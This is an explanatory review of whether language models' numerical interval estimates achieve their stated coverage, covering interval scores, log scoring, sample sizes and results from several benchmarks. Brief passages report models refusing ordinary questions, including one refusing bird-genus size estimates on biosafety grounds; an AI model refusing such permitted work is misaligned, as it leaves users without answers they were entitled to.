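# Are language models' numerical interval estimates too narrow, and can they be widened reliably?

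## What is an interval estimate, and how is it judged?

An interval estimate is a lower and an upper bound for an unknown number, with a stated probability that the number lies between them. Engineers, doctors and economists use such ranges to show how certain they are of a figure. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, can produce them too, and researchers have proposed using these models as cheap substitutes for the experts who usually provide them. Whether that is wise depends partly on whether ranges labelled "90%" contain the true value about nine times in ten.

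Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027. The model estimated about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and added a "plausible range" of roughly 4.52 to 4.96 million, although the prompt had not requested a range. "Plausible" could mean an even chance or near certainty, so no later census can show whether the range was too narrow. Their benchmark, *QuantSightBench*, has 1,000 forecasting questions. Its prompt names a probability, usually 90%, and requests a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. The probability that the prompt requests, or that the answer states, is the interval's nominal level.

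### Credible, prediction and confidence intervals

Statisticians have three names for such ranges, depending on what is unknown and where the range comes from.

A credible interval is a range that expresses incomplete knowledge of a fixed value. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, for example, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for figures such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness, a personality trait. A prediction interval is for a value that has not yet been determined. Qin and Andriushchenko asked for one such value, the world's silver supply deficit in 2025, from models whose knowledge ended before September of that year.

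A confidence interval is calculated from a sample, and its probability describes the procedure. If the calculation were repeated on many fresh samples, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes confidence intervals from credible intervals by what is fixed. For a confidence interval, the true value is fixed and the bounds vary from sample to sample, whereas for a credible interval, the data and bounds are fixed and the probability is spread over the possible true values. Credible intervals are therefore not generally guaranteed to contain the true value at their stated rate under repeated sampling.

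Quadrupling a sample roughly halves the width of a confidence interval but leaves a prediction interval almost unchanged, as *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) points out. A survey of 4,000 incomes estimates the average income about twice as precisely as a survey of 1,000, but the next person's income remains about as hard to predict. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which models work as data analysts, includes both kinds of interval, with 95% intervals for the size of a causal effect and 90% prediction intervals for rows of data the model has not seen.

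Studies of language models often mix up the names for different kinds of interval. Hobor and colleagues request a "confidence interval" in their prompt, report the answers as "credible intervals", and describe their correction as a method for adjusting "prediction intervals". Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, refer to confidence intervals throughout but concede in an appendix that they are studying credible intervals. There they also sensibly require that the probabilities behind a model's range be the same from run to run, or be an average over runs. Otherwise, one could excuse any narrow range as a faithful report of that run.

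The confusion matters little for scoring, because a range either contains the true value or doesn't. But it might make the answers worse, because a model that takes "95% confidence interval" literally could return the sampling error of a published survey, which is usually much smaller than the model's own uncertainty about what the survey found.

### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of questions on which the interval contains the true value, meaning *l* ≤ *y* ≤ *u* for bounds *l* and *u* and true value *y*. Good 90% intervals have coverage close to 90%. Coverage below the nominal level is called undercoverage, and it means the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

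An interval's width is *u* − *l*. GPT-5.1's range for Montreal is 440,000 people wide. Hobor and colleagues divide the width by the model's point estimate to compare widths across questions. For Montreal, this gives about 9%.

Coverage alone is easy to game. Qin and Andriushchenko note that a model which always answers "minus infinity to plus infinity" achieves perfect coverage. A model can hit a 90% target just as easily with uninformative intervals, by answering "zero to a quadrillion" to nine questions in ten and "between 3 and 3.1" to the tenth, whatever the questions are. Average width alone is no better as a target, because a model can minimize it by giving intervals of zero width.

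### The interval score

The usual remedy is a penalty that combines width and misses, which the statistician Robert Winkler described in 1972. Write α for one minus the nominal level, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The interval score, or Winkler score, is then

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from the true value to the nearer bound, if it lies outside}).$$

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, break the interval score into three parts: the width of the interval, a penalty when the true value falls below the lower bound, and a penalty when it falls above the upper bound. A lower score is better.

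For a 90% interval, the penalty multiplier 2/α is 20. Suppose the range is [80, 120] and the true value is 130. The width is 40, and missing by 10 adds a penalty of 200, so the score is 240. The wider range [60, 140] contains 130, so its score is its width, 80. If the true value is 100, both ranges contain it, and the wider one gets the worse score, 80 rather than 40.

The penalty for a miss rises with the nominal level. Each unit by which an interval misses the true value adds 10 to the score at 80% and 200 at 99%, so a 10-unit miss by [80, 120] scores 140 at 80% and 2,040 at 99%. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasts that uses the 80% version, calls intervals that are too wide "cowardice" and those that are too narrow "recklessness".

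The factor 2/α gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the interval they believe. Suppose a forecaster is choosing the upper bound of a 90% interval, where 2/α is 20, and considers raising it by one unit. That adds 1 to the score for the extra width, but subtracts 20 if the truth lies above the new bound. Raising the bound therefore lowers the expected score until the chance of a truth above it falls to 5%. The lower bound works the same way. The interval with the lowest expected score thus runs from the forecaster's 5% quantile, the value with a 5% chance of the truth lying below it, to the 95% quantile. Widening or narrowing that interval raises the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Epstein and colleagues prove the same result by setting the slope of the expected score to zero at the lower bound *L*. This gives (2/α)*F*(*L*) − 1 = 0,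 where *F*(*L*) is the probability of a value below *L*, and so *F*(*L*) = α/2.

A model gets its best expected Winkler score by leaving equal probability outside each end of its interval. Many people would instead understand "a 90% interval" as the shortest range with a 90% chance of being right. For a lopsided quantity, such as the death toll of the next large earthquake, the shortest range sits lower than the equal-tailed one. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that, for practically relevant kinds of distribution, no score can make the shortest interval the best report. They also proved that Winkler's score is essentially the only proper score for equal-tailed intervals that treats both sides alike and does not change when the same amount is added to every value. A model that gives shortest intervals can therefore have perfect coverage and still score slightly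 worse. The prompts in these studies state a probability but do not say how to split the remainder between the two ends, so some loss is possible, though it is unlikely to be large compared with the penalty for misses.

A score on a single question is weak evidence of skill, because luck determines whether a narrow or a wide interval scores better. Researchers therefore average scores across questions, and the average is still a proper score. It can be split into interval width and penalties for misses, which shows why a forecaster scored poorly. Bracher and colleagues compared two statistical models on the 2016/17 influenza season in the United States. The models' 80% intervals were similarly wide and covered 88% and 100% of the outcomes, both above the nominal 80%. The first model still scored worse because of the penalties for its misses.

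*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) observes that applying the score to confidence intervals reverses what is fixed and what is random, because it treats the true mean as a random draw and the bounds as estimates of its quantiles. *CausalDS* scores its effect intervals this way. The reversal seems harmless across a large collection of questions with different true values.

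### Scoring on logarithms

The score is in the same units as the answer, so multiplying the bounds and the truth by a million also multiplies the score by a million. This is awkward when a benchmark mixes populations with death tolls. Qin and Andriushchenko's questions include the number of confirmed deaths in the Air India crash of 2025, which was 260. A range of [200, 300] for that question adds 100 to the total, while the Montreal range adds 440,000 through its width alone. The crash question therefore has almost no effect on a plain average.

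Many researchers therefore compute the score from the logarithms of the bounds and the truth. Width becomes log(*u*/*l*), and a miss above the range adds 2/α times log(*y*/*u*) to the score. With natural logarithms, the range [80, 120] with truth 130 scores 0.41 for width and 1.60 for the miss, about 2.0 in all, while [60, 140] scores 0.85. These scores stay the same if every number is a million times larger. The Montreal range now has a width of 0.09 and the crash range 0.41, which correctly reflects that the crash range is much looser in proportion. Qin and Andriushchenko call the average of such scores the mean log interval score. FermiEval, a benchmark by Epstein and colleagues, has a similar effect because the model gives its bounds as whole powers of ten. Its questions ask for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania.

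If logarithms are taken before scoring, forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting honestly, because taking logarithms keeps numbers in order, and the 5% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 5% quantile. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, warn against computing the ordinary score first and then taking its logarithm. That score is no longer proper, and overconfident forecasters came out best under it in their simulated example, so using it would be a particularly serious mistake in a study of overconfidence.

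Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so a common fix is to add a small constant, such as 1, to every value first. The choice of constant affects scores and rankings, but by Bosse and colleagues' rule of thumb its effect is negligible once the quantity is more than fifty times the constant. Using logarithms also changes how much different errors count. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on the log scale, the rankings of the forecasting models changed. Overshooting at a peak mattered less, and failing to predict an upswing while case numbers were still low mattered more.

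*CausalDS* adjusts for scale by dividing each effect interval's score by one plus the size of the true effect, and it caps each question's score at 10. At the 95% level, each unit of a miss adds 40 to the score before the division, so a miss as large as the effect reaches the cap once the effect is at least one third. The cap keeps one very large miss from dominating the average, but it also weakens the incentive to widen intervals, because a worse miss adds no penalty once the score has reached the cap.

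### How many questions it takes

Measured coverage is a proportion, so it is subject to sampling error. If the true coverage is *p* and there are *n* independent questions, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true figure, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Epstein and colleagues found average coverage of 65% for intervals with a nominal level of 99%, on a test set of 500 questions. For one model with 65% coverage on that many questions, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. Chance could therefore shift the measured figure to 61% or 69%, but it could not plausibly explain the gap between 99% and 65%.

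| Questions | Standard error at 65% coverage | A study with this many |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18 points | *CausalDS*, effect intervals per run on its "realistic" exam |
| 25 | 10 points | Hobor and colleagues, web-search trial, per dataset |
| 100 | 5 points | Hobor and colleagues, main test, per dataset |
| 500 | 2 points | Epstein and colleagues |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | Qin and Andriushchenko |

With very few questions, or coverage near 0 or 100%, even the formula fails: seven hits out of seven would have a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions, copes better. For *k* hits on *n* questions, and with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

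$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}.$$

If a model's intervals contain the correct answer on seven out of seven questions, the Wilson range for its true coverage is 65% to 100%. For four out of seven, the range is 25% to 84%. A handful of questions is therefore hardly enough to distinguish excellent intervals from poor ones. With a hundred questions, the range is narrower but still wide. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026), a study of models that claim abilities they lack, gives the Wilson range for 91 cases out of 100 as 83.8% to 95.2%, so a model with 91% measured coverage on 100 questions might have true coverage of 85%.

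The number of questions needed depends on the purpose. Fifty are enough to show that a model's 90% intervals are too narrow if they contain the true value only 40% of the time. It takes 900 to check, with a standard error of one percentage point, that a correction such as conformal prediction, which sets interval sizes from past errors, has brought coverage to 90%.

Repeated runs of the same questions add less information than new questions would. *CausalDS* pools 2,231 intervals from twelve models and three runs of each exam, but several models tend to miss the same hard questions, so the formula with *n* = 2,231 would overstate the result's precision. Sampling error also doesn't account for how the questions were chosen. *MARC* (2026), a paper on generating computer models of jointed objects, reports Wilson intervals for its results and notes that they do not make a hand-picked test set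 a random sample. The same applies to coverage, which can also differ considerably between kinds of question within one test set.

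## How often do models' intervals contain the true value for quantities that already exist?

Models' intervals usually contain the true value much less often than they should. In the largest test of recent models, Hobor and colleagues asked for 95% intervals for 400 population statistics, and the intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. Other studies found smaller shortfalls, and for some kinds of question the intervals were too wide.

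### Population statistics

Hobor and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four datasets, which cover personality traits by country, the health of Americans (from NHANES, a government survey), rates of conditions such as diabetes and obesity around the world, and jobs and salaries from the recruitment website Glassdoor. One question asks for the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data and aimed for figures that had not been published in that form, so that models would have to estimate them.

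Nine of the eleven models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and most of these ran at three levels of effort. The intervals from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. No model exceeded 44% at any level of effort, and the two models without reasoning were about as overconfident as the others.

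The models did not answer every question, and Haiku gave no usable interval for about a quarter of them, mostly because it refused or asked for clarification. This probably raised the measured coverage, since a model looks better than it is if it skips the hard questions. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-Reasoner at its lowest effort reached its output limit on 89% of the questions before giving an answer, and its median error on the remaining 45 or so was 5.9%. At its highest effort, it answered every question, and its median error was 24.2%. Even if Haiku's intervals had contained the true value for every question it skipped, its coverage would have been only 32%.

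The true values are also imperfect, because they come from samples. Hobor and colleagues left out small groups, using thresholds such as 500 responses. With 500 responses, the standard error of a percentage is at most 2.2 points. For a trait that 2% of a group has, the standard error is 0.6 points, nearly a third of the figure, so even an interval centered on the population's exact rate could miss the rate in the sample. But sampling error is far too small to explain the misses on common conditions. On the percentage questions from the American health survey, the models' median guess was 18.0% and the median true value was 40.3%, a gap ten times the largest standard error.

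Some questions are also vague. The one about conscientious Germans gives no cut-off for an "extremely high" score. A model can give a wider range to allow for this, so I would still count a miss here as a fault in the interval.

### Asking for a higher level

Two studies asked models for intervals at several confidence levels, and in both, coverage hardly changed with the level requested. A model whose 95% intervals contain the true value only 40% of the time may therefore do little better when asked for 99% or 99.9% intervals.

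Epstein and colleagues asked models for 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% intervals on the 500 test questions in FermiEval. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the true value 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%, differences small enough to be chance. Average coverage across models was about 65% at the 99% level, and three open-source models were also overconfident. Epstein and colleagues suggest that models neglect the tails of their own probability distributions, so asking for higher confidence widens the intervals only slightly.

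The prompt allowed only whole powers of ten as bounds. This should have raised coverage, because a model whose estimated range was 300 to 5,000 would have to widen it to 100–10,000 to cover all of it. The low figure is therefore more striking than it would be with exact bounds.

One reason to be careful with this study is that it tested small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok (Grok-3-mini in the paper's text, but Grok-4-fast in its table of scores). These were already well behind the best models when the study appeared in October 2025.

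FermiEval's answer key is also unreliable. The questions come from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and each answer is the power of ten that "best approximates" the solution. Some answers seem to be wrong. For example, the key gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. But Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres, and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so it would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁴. FermiEval would therefore count a correct interval of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ as a miss.

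Errors like this one probably don't explain the whole gap, because about a third of the answer key would have to be wrong and the misses are larger than such errors would produce. At the 99% level, each power of ten by which an interval misses adds 200 to its score. GPT-4o-mini's average score was 238, so its intervals missed by at most 1.2 powers of ten on average across all questions. Only 36% of the intervals missed, so the average miss was about three powers of ten, or a factor of a thousand. A few very large misses may account for much of that average. My guess is that the true coverage is somewhat above 65% but still far below 99%.

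*Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) found the same insensitivity with a different set of about 6,900 questions from FinQA (questions about companies' financial reports), medical exams, and MMLU (a broad collection of exam questions). The researchers kept only questions with numerical answers and removed the multiple-choice options. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini at five nominal levels. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's coverage at each level.

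| Questions | 60% requested | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 17% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Medical exams | 60% | 60% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| MMLU | 69% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 67% |
| MMLU, with step-by-step reasoning | 81% | 81% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

Coverage rises only on the finance questions, by about four points between the 60% and 95% levels. The older GPT-3.5-turbo did worse. Its 95% intervals contained the true value for 6% of finance questions, 48% of medicine questions and 59% of MMLU questions.

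The finance result is hard to interpret. FinQA's questions depend on figures in a particular company's report, but the prompt template contains only instructions and the question. If the models never saw the reports, they had almost no chance of answering correctly. They could still have given very wide ranges, and 21% coverage means they usually did not. But this result is weak evidence of how well models judge their uncertainty on questions they can sensibly attempt.

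The prompt also seems to contain a mistake. As Bahaj and colleagues print it, the truth should have only a (100 − *c*/2)% chance of falling below the lower bound for a level of *c*%. At 95%, this gives 52.5%, when the correct figure is 2.5%. The prompt's next sentence correctly tells the model to be *c*% sure that the answer lies between the bounds. If the models received the faulty formula, the contradiction might have made them ignore the requested level. It can't be the full explanation, because Epstein and colleagues' prompt has no such formula and their results varied just as little with the requested level.

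Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the requested confidence level and the length of the interval. This adds little evidence, because they used raw lengths and the answers run from single digits to trillions, so differences in scale could hide a real increase in width. Their measure of relative length is more informative. It shows the widest intervals for finance, narrower ones for medicine and the narrowest for MMLU, while coverage was lowest for finance and highest for MMLU. So the models gave wider intervals on topics they knew less about, but not nearly wide enough.

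### Intervals that are too wide

When Bahaj and colleagues requested 60% intervals for MMLU questions, GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 69%, or 81% with step-by-step reasoning, so the intervals were too wide for their label. Step-by-step coverage was also 81% at the 80% level, but this match is weak evidence of good calibration because coverage would have been about the same whatever the label. Many of MMLU's numerical questions are mathematics problems with exact answers, so coverage probably depends mostly on how many problems the model can solve and little on the width of the intervals.

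Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, found another case of intervals that were too wide. They tested models on 178 statistics: 43 about jobs from Glassdoor, 61 about company finance from PitchBook, and 74 about health from NHANES. Most are averages for a narrowly defined group, such as the funding raised by non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees. The models included GPT-4, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Llama.

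Each model gave a full probability distribution by choosing a type, such as a normal curve, and setting its centre and spread. Renda and colleagues then counted how many true values lay within a given number of standard deviations of the centre. For a normal curve, about 95% should lie within two standard deviations, so counting the values in that range is equivalent to checking the coverage of a 95% interval.

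The distributions were too narrow for company finance and health, and too wide for salaries and other job data. For health and jobs, the best models had more than 80% of the true values within two standard deviations. For company finance, they needed three standard deviations to include 80%, when three should include 99.7%. Because there were so few questions per topic, these shares have standard errors of about five or six percentage points. The shortfall for finance is much larger than that, but small differences between topics could be due to chance.

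Renda and colleagues compared o4-mini's central estimates with the average of five randomly chosen records. The model's estimate was closer to the truth 74% of the time on health but only 37% of the time on jobs, its worst topic by this measure. Jobs was also the topic on which models were underconfident, so their wider intervals there did not come with good estimates.

Renda and colleagues found that a model's widest distributions went with its largest errors within health, but not reliably within finance or jobs. If width carries little information about error, multiplying every interval by a number large enough to catch the worst misses will leave many other intervals much wider than they need to be.

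These results are surprisingly different from those of Hobor and colleagues, who used two of the same data sources and found severe overconfidence in every domain. The models in OpenEstimate were older, so progress can't explain why they did better. Part of the reason may be the prompts. OpenEstimate told models to express uncertainty about the population-level figure and to reason about the range it might fall in. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval", and models may have taken this literally, as a survey's sampling error. The questions also differed, since many of Hobor and colleagues' asked for percentages and OpenEstimate's mostly asked for averages. Nobody seems to have given the same questions to the same models with both prompts, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributed.

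Difficulty may also help explain why some intervals are too wide. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty directly with a test called LifeEval. The test gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. This reverses the usual task, because the researchers set the width and the model supplies the probability. They could calculate the correct probability from American life tables, so luck did not affect the scores.

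| Range around the guess | Average stated probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year either side | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years either side | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The eleven models were badly overconfident about the narrow range and underconfident about the wide one. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A similar effect could explain OpenEstimate's results, since average salaries vary much less between groups than the funding of young companies does.

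The averages obscure a large difference between reasoning models and chat models. The five reasoning models' stated confidence averaged 53.5%, and the actual figure was 54.2%. The typical gap was also under four points within bands of similar confidence, so the close averages did not result from large errors cancelling out. The six chat models' stated confidence averaged 66.5%, but the actual figure was 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 was the worst of them. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with the difficulty of the question.

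LifeEval mainly tests whether a model can report a known spread, because how much lifespans vary is public knowledge and the models may have seen the life tables in training. Its results therefore don't show that reasoning models have solved the problem. To estimate the share of Germans with a rare personality trait, a model has to judge how wrong its own guess might be, and the reasoning models Hobor and colleagues tested were very bad at that.

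### Larger and newer models

Larger models usually have better coverage. Besides the gap between Opus and Haiku, Hobor and colleagues found coverage of 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 14.8% for a smaller GPT-5 model. Companies do not publish the sizes of these models, so the researchers inferred them from each company's product range. The larger models' guesses were also closer to the truth. Opus had a median error of about 23%, compared with about 90% for Haiku, and an interval of a given width is more likely to contain the truth if its centre is closer to it. The larger models may therefore have better coverage because they know more, rather than because they have a better sense of what they don't know. Gemini 3 Pro's results fit this explanation. Its median error was only 16% to 21%, among the lowest in the study, but its 95% intervals had coverage of at most 44%.

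Larger models are not always less overconfident. On LifeEval, the larger of two Llama 3.1 models was more accurate than the smaller one but also more overconfident. Its stated confidence was 72.0% and its accuracy 53.5%, compared with 59.9% and 48.4% for the smaller model. *CausalDS*, in which models calculate intervals from data, found only a loose link between coverage and overall performance. The model with the best coverage on its "realistic" exam did not have the highest score.

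As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published measurements of interval coverage for existing quantities on models released since mid-year. The newest models with usable figures are those in Hobor and colleagues' April study, and they are now several generations old. This is a serious gap because coverage can differ greatly between models, as it does between Haiku and Opus.

The closest evidence is a small amateur test from July 2026, *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*. Its author asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their estimates for the sizes of bird genera, families and orders. The outer two percentiles form an 80% interval, so the data could show how often the interval contained the true value, but the post's summary gives other measures. According to the summary, Sonnet 5 was much better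 calibrated than the other models on groups whose classification is settled, while Opus did better on disputed ones. The author considers 54 questions per model too few to separate the best models and estimates that comparing Sonnet 5 with Opus would take over 3,000. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer on biosafety grounds.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that newer models are still overconfident, at least on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, the model gave itself a 62% chance of resolving each one, and it resolved 10% of them. This gap is larger than most on LifeEval. But the study tested the model's confidence in its ability to do research, not its knowledge of a number, and the hard-easy effect would predict overconfidence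 on problems this difficult. It would therefore be risky to infer from this result how wide the same model's interval for a salary or a disease rate would be.

*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) may provide a more direct comparison. This registered study asks both people and models for full distributions of belief and checks whether these are narrower than the true distributions. Other researchers could submit predictions of the results until June 5, 2026, but the results do not appear to be public yet.

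## How often do models' intervals contain the outcome when they forecast?

Models' intervals contain the right answer more often for forecasts than for population statistics, but still less often than they should. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models for 90% intervals on the 1,000 questions in QuantSightBench, the best model's intervals contained the outcome 79.1% of the time and the worst model's 61.5%. Coverage on real forecasts is probably lower still, because newspapers had already printed the answers to some of the questions. Live forecasting tournaments avoid that problem, but their organisers publish accuracy scores, from which readers can learn little about the width of the intervals.

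### How QuantSightBench works

Qin and Andriushchenko used an automated pipeline to turn news articles into questions with numerical answers. They kept only questions whose answers were meant to depend on uncertain future events. The questions had resolution dates between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. About a quarter concern business, finance and technology, and nearly a fifth concern politics. The rest cover topics such as transport, crime, sport and education.

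In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 news articles from outlets such as CNN, Deutsche Welle and the *Hindustan Times*. The model wrote a query, received one to five articles, and then either searched again or gave its interval. The prompt instructed models to fall back on prior knowledge "with wide intervals" if they found nothing relevant, which should have made narrow intervals less likely.

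The articles date from January to August 2025, which keeps later news from leaking in. A model forecasting a figure for January 2026 therefore had news at least four months old. Old news makes the questions harder, but it doesn't justify low coverage, because a well-calibrated forecaster would give wider intervals to compensate.

### Coverage by model

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
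| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals missed the outcome about twice as often as 90% intervals should, and DeepSeek v3.2's missed it nearly four times as often. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so all of these shortfalls in coverage are too large to be due to chance, but the order of models next to each other in the table could easily be.

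Qin and Andriushchenko report that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had better coverage than their predecessors from the same company. However, GPT-5.4's coverage was only 0.7 points higher than GPT-5.1's, which is less than the standard error, and GPT-5.1 had the better interval score on the log scale. Wide intervals don't guarantee good coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide but still missed almost a third of the outcomes.

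The same models did much worse on the population statistics in Hobor and colleagues' study. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time on those questions. When Qin and Andriushchenko gave it background information for forecasts, its 90% intervals contained the outcome 65% to 73% of the time, depending on reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Pro's coverage was at most 44% on the population statistics and about 64% on the forecasts. One plausible reason is that many forecasts have an obvious starting point, such as last year's figure or the latest news report, while a question about conscientious Germans has nothing similar. The prompts also differed, so the comparison can't show that forecasting itself is easier.

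### Large numbers

Coverage fell as the true value rose. Most models had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but when it was above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that "scale awareness" is a major weakness, meaning models struggle to judge how uncertain a very large quantity is.

That may be right, but part of the fall could come from sorting the questions by their true values. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives the range 60,000 to 100,000 for many similar quantities. About 5% of the outcomes will be above 100,000. Those are all misses, and they all fall in the top group, so that group includes misses from questions whose answers were expected to be smaller. The effect is probably too small to explain a fall of 20 or 30 points, since most questions are not that close to a boundary between groups. Sorting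 by the model's median would remove most of it.

Small answers are also easier to cover than answers such as 1,437,000, because many of them are counts with few plausible values. A range of 2 to 5, for example, includes four whole numbers out of perhaps ten serious possibilities.

Unit errors could also raise scores. If a model answers in thousands when the question asks for single units, its interval is off by a factor of 1,000, which adds 20 × ln(1,000), or about 138, to its score for that question on the log scale at the 90% level. Gemini 3 Pro's average score for the largest quantities was 23.7, while most models' averages were somewhat above 10. Unit errors of this size on one question in six would alone be enough to produce Gemini's average. Qin and Andriushchenko don't report how common such errors were, but a count would be useful because no reasonable widening of an interval can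 correct them.

Scores were also poor for answers between 0 and 1. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that fractions and rates require a different kind of reasoning. The logarithms may be partly responsible, since a forecast of 0.5% when the truth is 0.1% is wrong by a factor of five, even though the difference is only 0.4 percentage points.

### Number of searches

Models' intervals contained the outcome less often on questions where they searched more. Across all models, coverage was about 86% on questions where the model finished after one round of searching and 65% where it took five. Interval scores also worsened sharply.

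Qin and Andriushchenko think the searches themselves did no harm. In their view, a model keeps searching when a question is hard, so the number of rounds reflects difficulty. This is the most likely explanation, and it fits their finding that access to search generally improved coverage. But the figures combine eleven models, and if the weaker models also tended to search more, some of the fall in coverage would reflect differences between models. Comparing one-round and five-round questions within each model would settle this. To rule out harm from searching, the researchers would have to fix the number of rounds in advance, so that it did not depend on difficulty.

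The one-round figure is also high, only four points below the target. Some of those questions may have needed only one search because the answer was already in the news.

### Questions with published answers

Qin and Andriushchenko give three example questions, and models could have found the answers to at least two of them in news published well before the forecasting window opened. One asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments agreed on $300 billion at the United Nations climate summit in Baku in November 2024. Another is the question about the Air India crash of June 2025. Indian officials had put the death toll at 260 by July.

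The third is about the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. Its answer, 117.6 million ounces, appears to be a forecast that the Silver Institute, an industry body, published in April 2025. A final figure for the year is very unlikely to have existed by January 2026. If the answer is the Institute's forecast, a model could have matched it by finding that forecast, whatever the deficit turned out to be.

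The researchers tried to filter out questions that a model could answer by recall or simple arithmetic. Some clearly got through, but three examples can't show how common they are.

A model that finds the answer can give a very narrow interval around it and still be right nearly every time. Look-ups therefore raise measured coverage. Let *s* be the share of look-ups, *L* the coverage on them and *C* the coverage on all questions. The coverage *F* on the genuine forecasts is then

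$$F = \frac{C - sL}{1 - s}.$$

The table shows what this gives if intervals contain the answer on 98% of look-ups.

| Share of look-ups | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 75% | 62% |
| 10% | 77% | 73% | 57% |
| 20% | 74% | 70% | 52% |
| 40% | 67% | 60% | 37% |

Look-ups would make little difference if they were rare, but would make a moderate problem severe if they were common. The calculation assumes that every model is equally good at finding the answers. A weaker model might miss some, and its coverage on the real forecasts would then be somewhat better than the table suggests.

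Another bias may work in the opposite direction. The questions come from news articles, and journalists often report a number because it is surprising. A record fine is more likely to make the news than an ordinary one. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have low coverage on questions chosen this way. The researchers could measure the effect of look-ups by calculating coverage separately for questions whose answers already appear in their article collection. Removing the bias toward surprising numbers would be harder, because someone would have to write the questions before the outcomes were known.

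### Forecasting experiments

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Predictive Credit*. They asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to forecast the results of machine-learning experiments and recorded its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. No newspaper could have published the results, and surprising results played no part in choosing the experiments.

In the largest set of forecasts, DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted how a change to a prediction program would affect the program's performance in 144 cases, covering 24 datasets, each with three amounts of training data and two random starting points. Its 80% intervals contained the true effect 51.4% of the time when the prompt simply described the change. Ning and colleagues also added a card for explaining why the change should work, although only 66 of the 144 cards had any content. With the cards, the intervals were 21% wider but contained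 the true effect 49.3% of the time. In separate experiments on synthetic data, the model's 80% intervals contained 33 of 59 outcomes, or 56%. The Wilson confidence interval for that figure is 43% to 68%, well below 80%.

Results on the same dataset tend to be similar, so the 144 cases carry less information than 144 independent cases would. Even if they were equivalent to only 24 independent cases, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the shortfall would be nearly three times that.

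These are 80% intervals, so their coverage isn't directly comparable with that of QuantSightBench's 90% intervals. If forecast errors follow a normal curve, DeepSeek V4 Pro's intervals, with 51.4% coverage, were roughly 54% as wide as they should have been. DeepSeek v3.2's intervals on QuantSightBench, with 61.5% coverage, were roughly 53% as wide as they should have been. On this measure the newer model did about as well as the older one, but the tests were very different. V4 Pro had no search tool and ran at low reasoning effort on the 24 datasets.

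### Live tournaments

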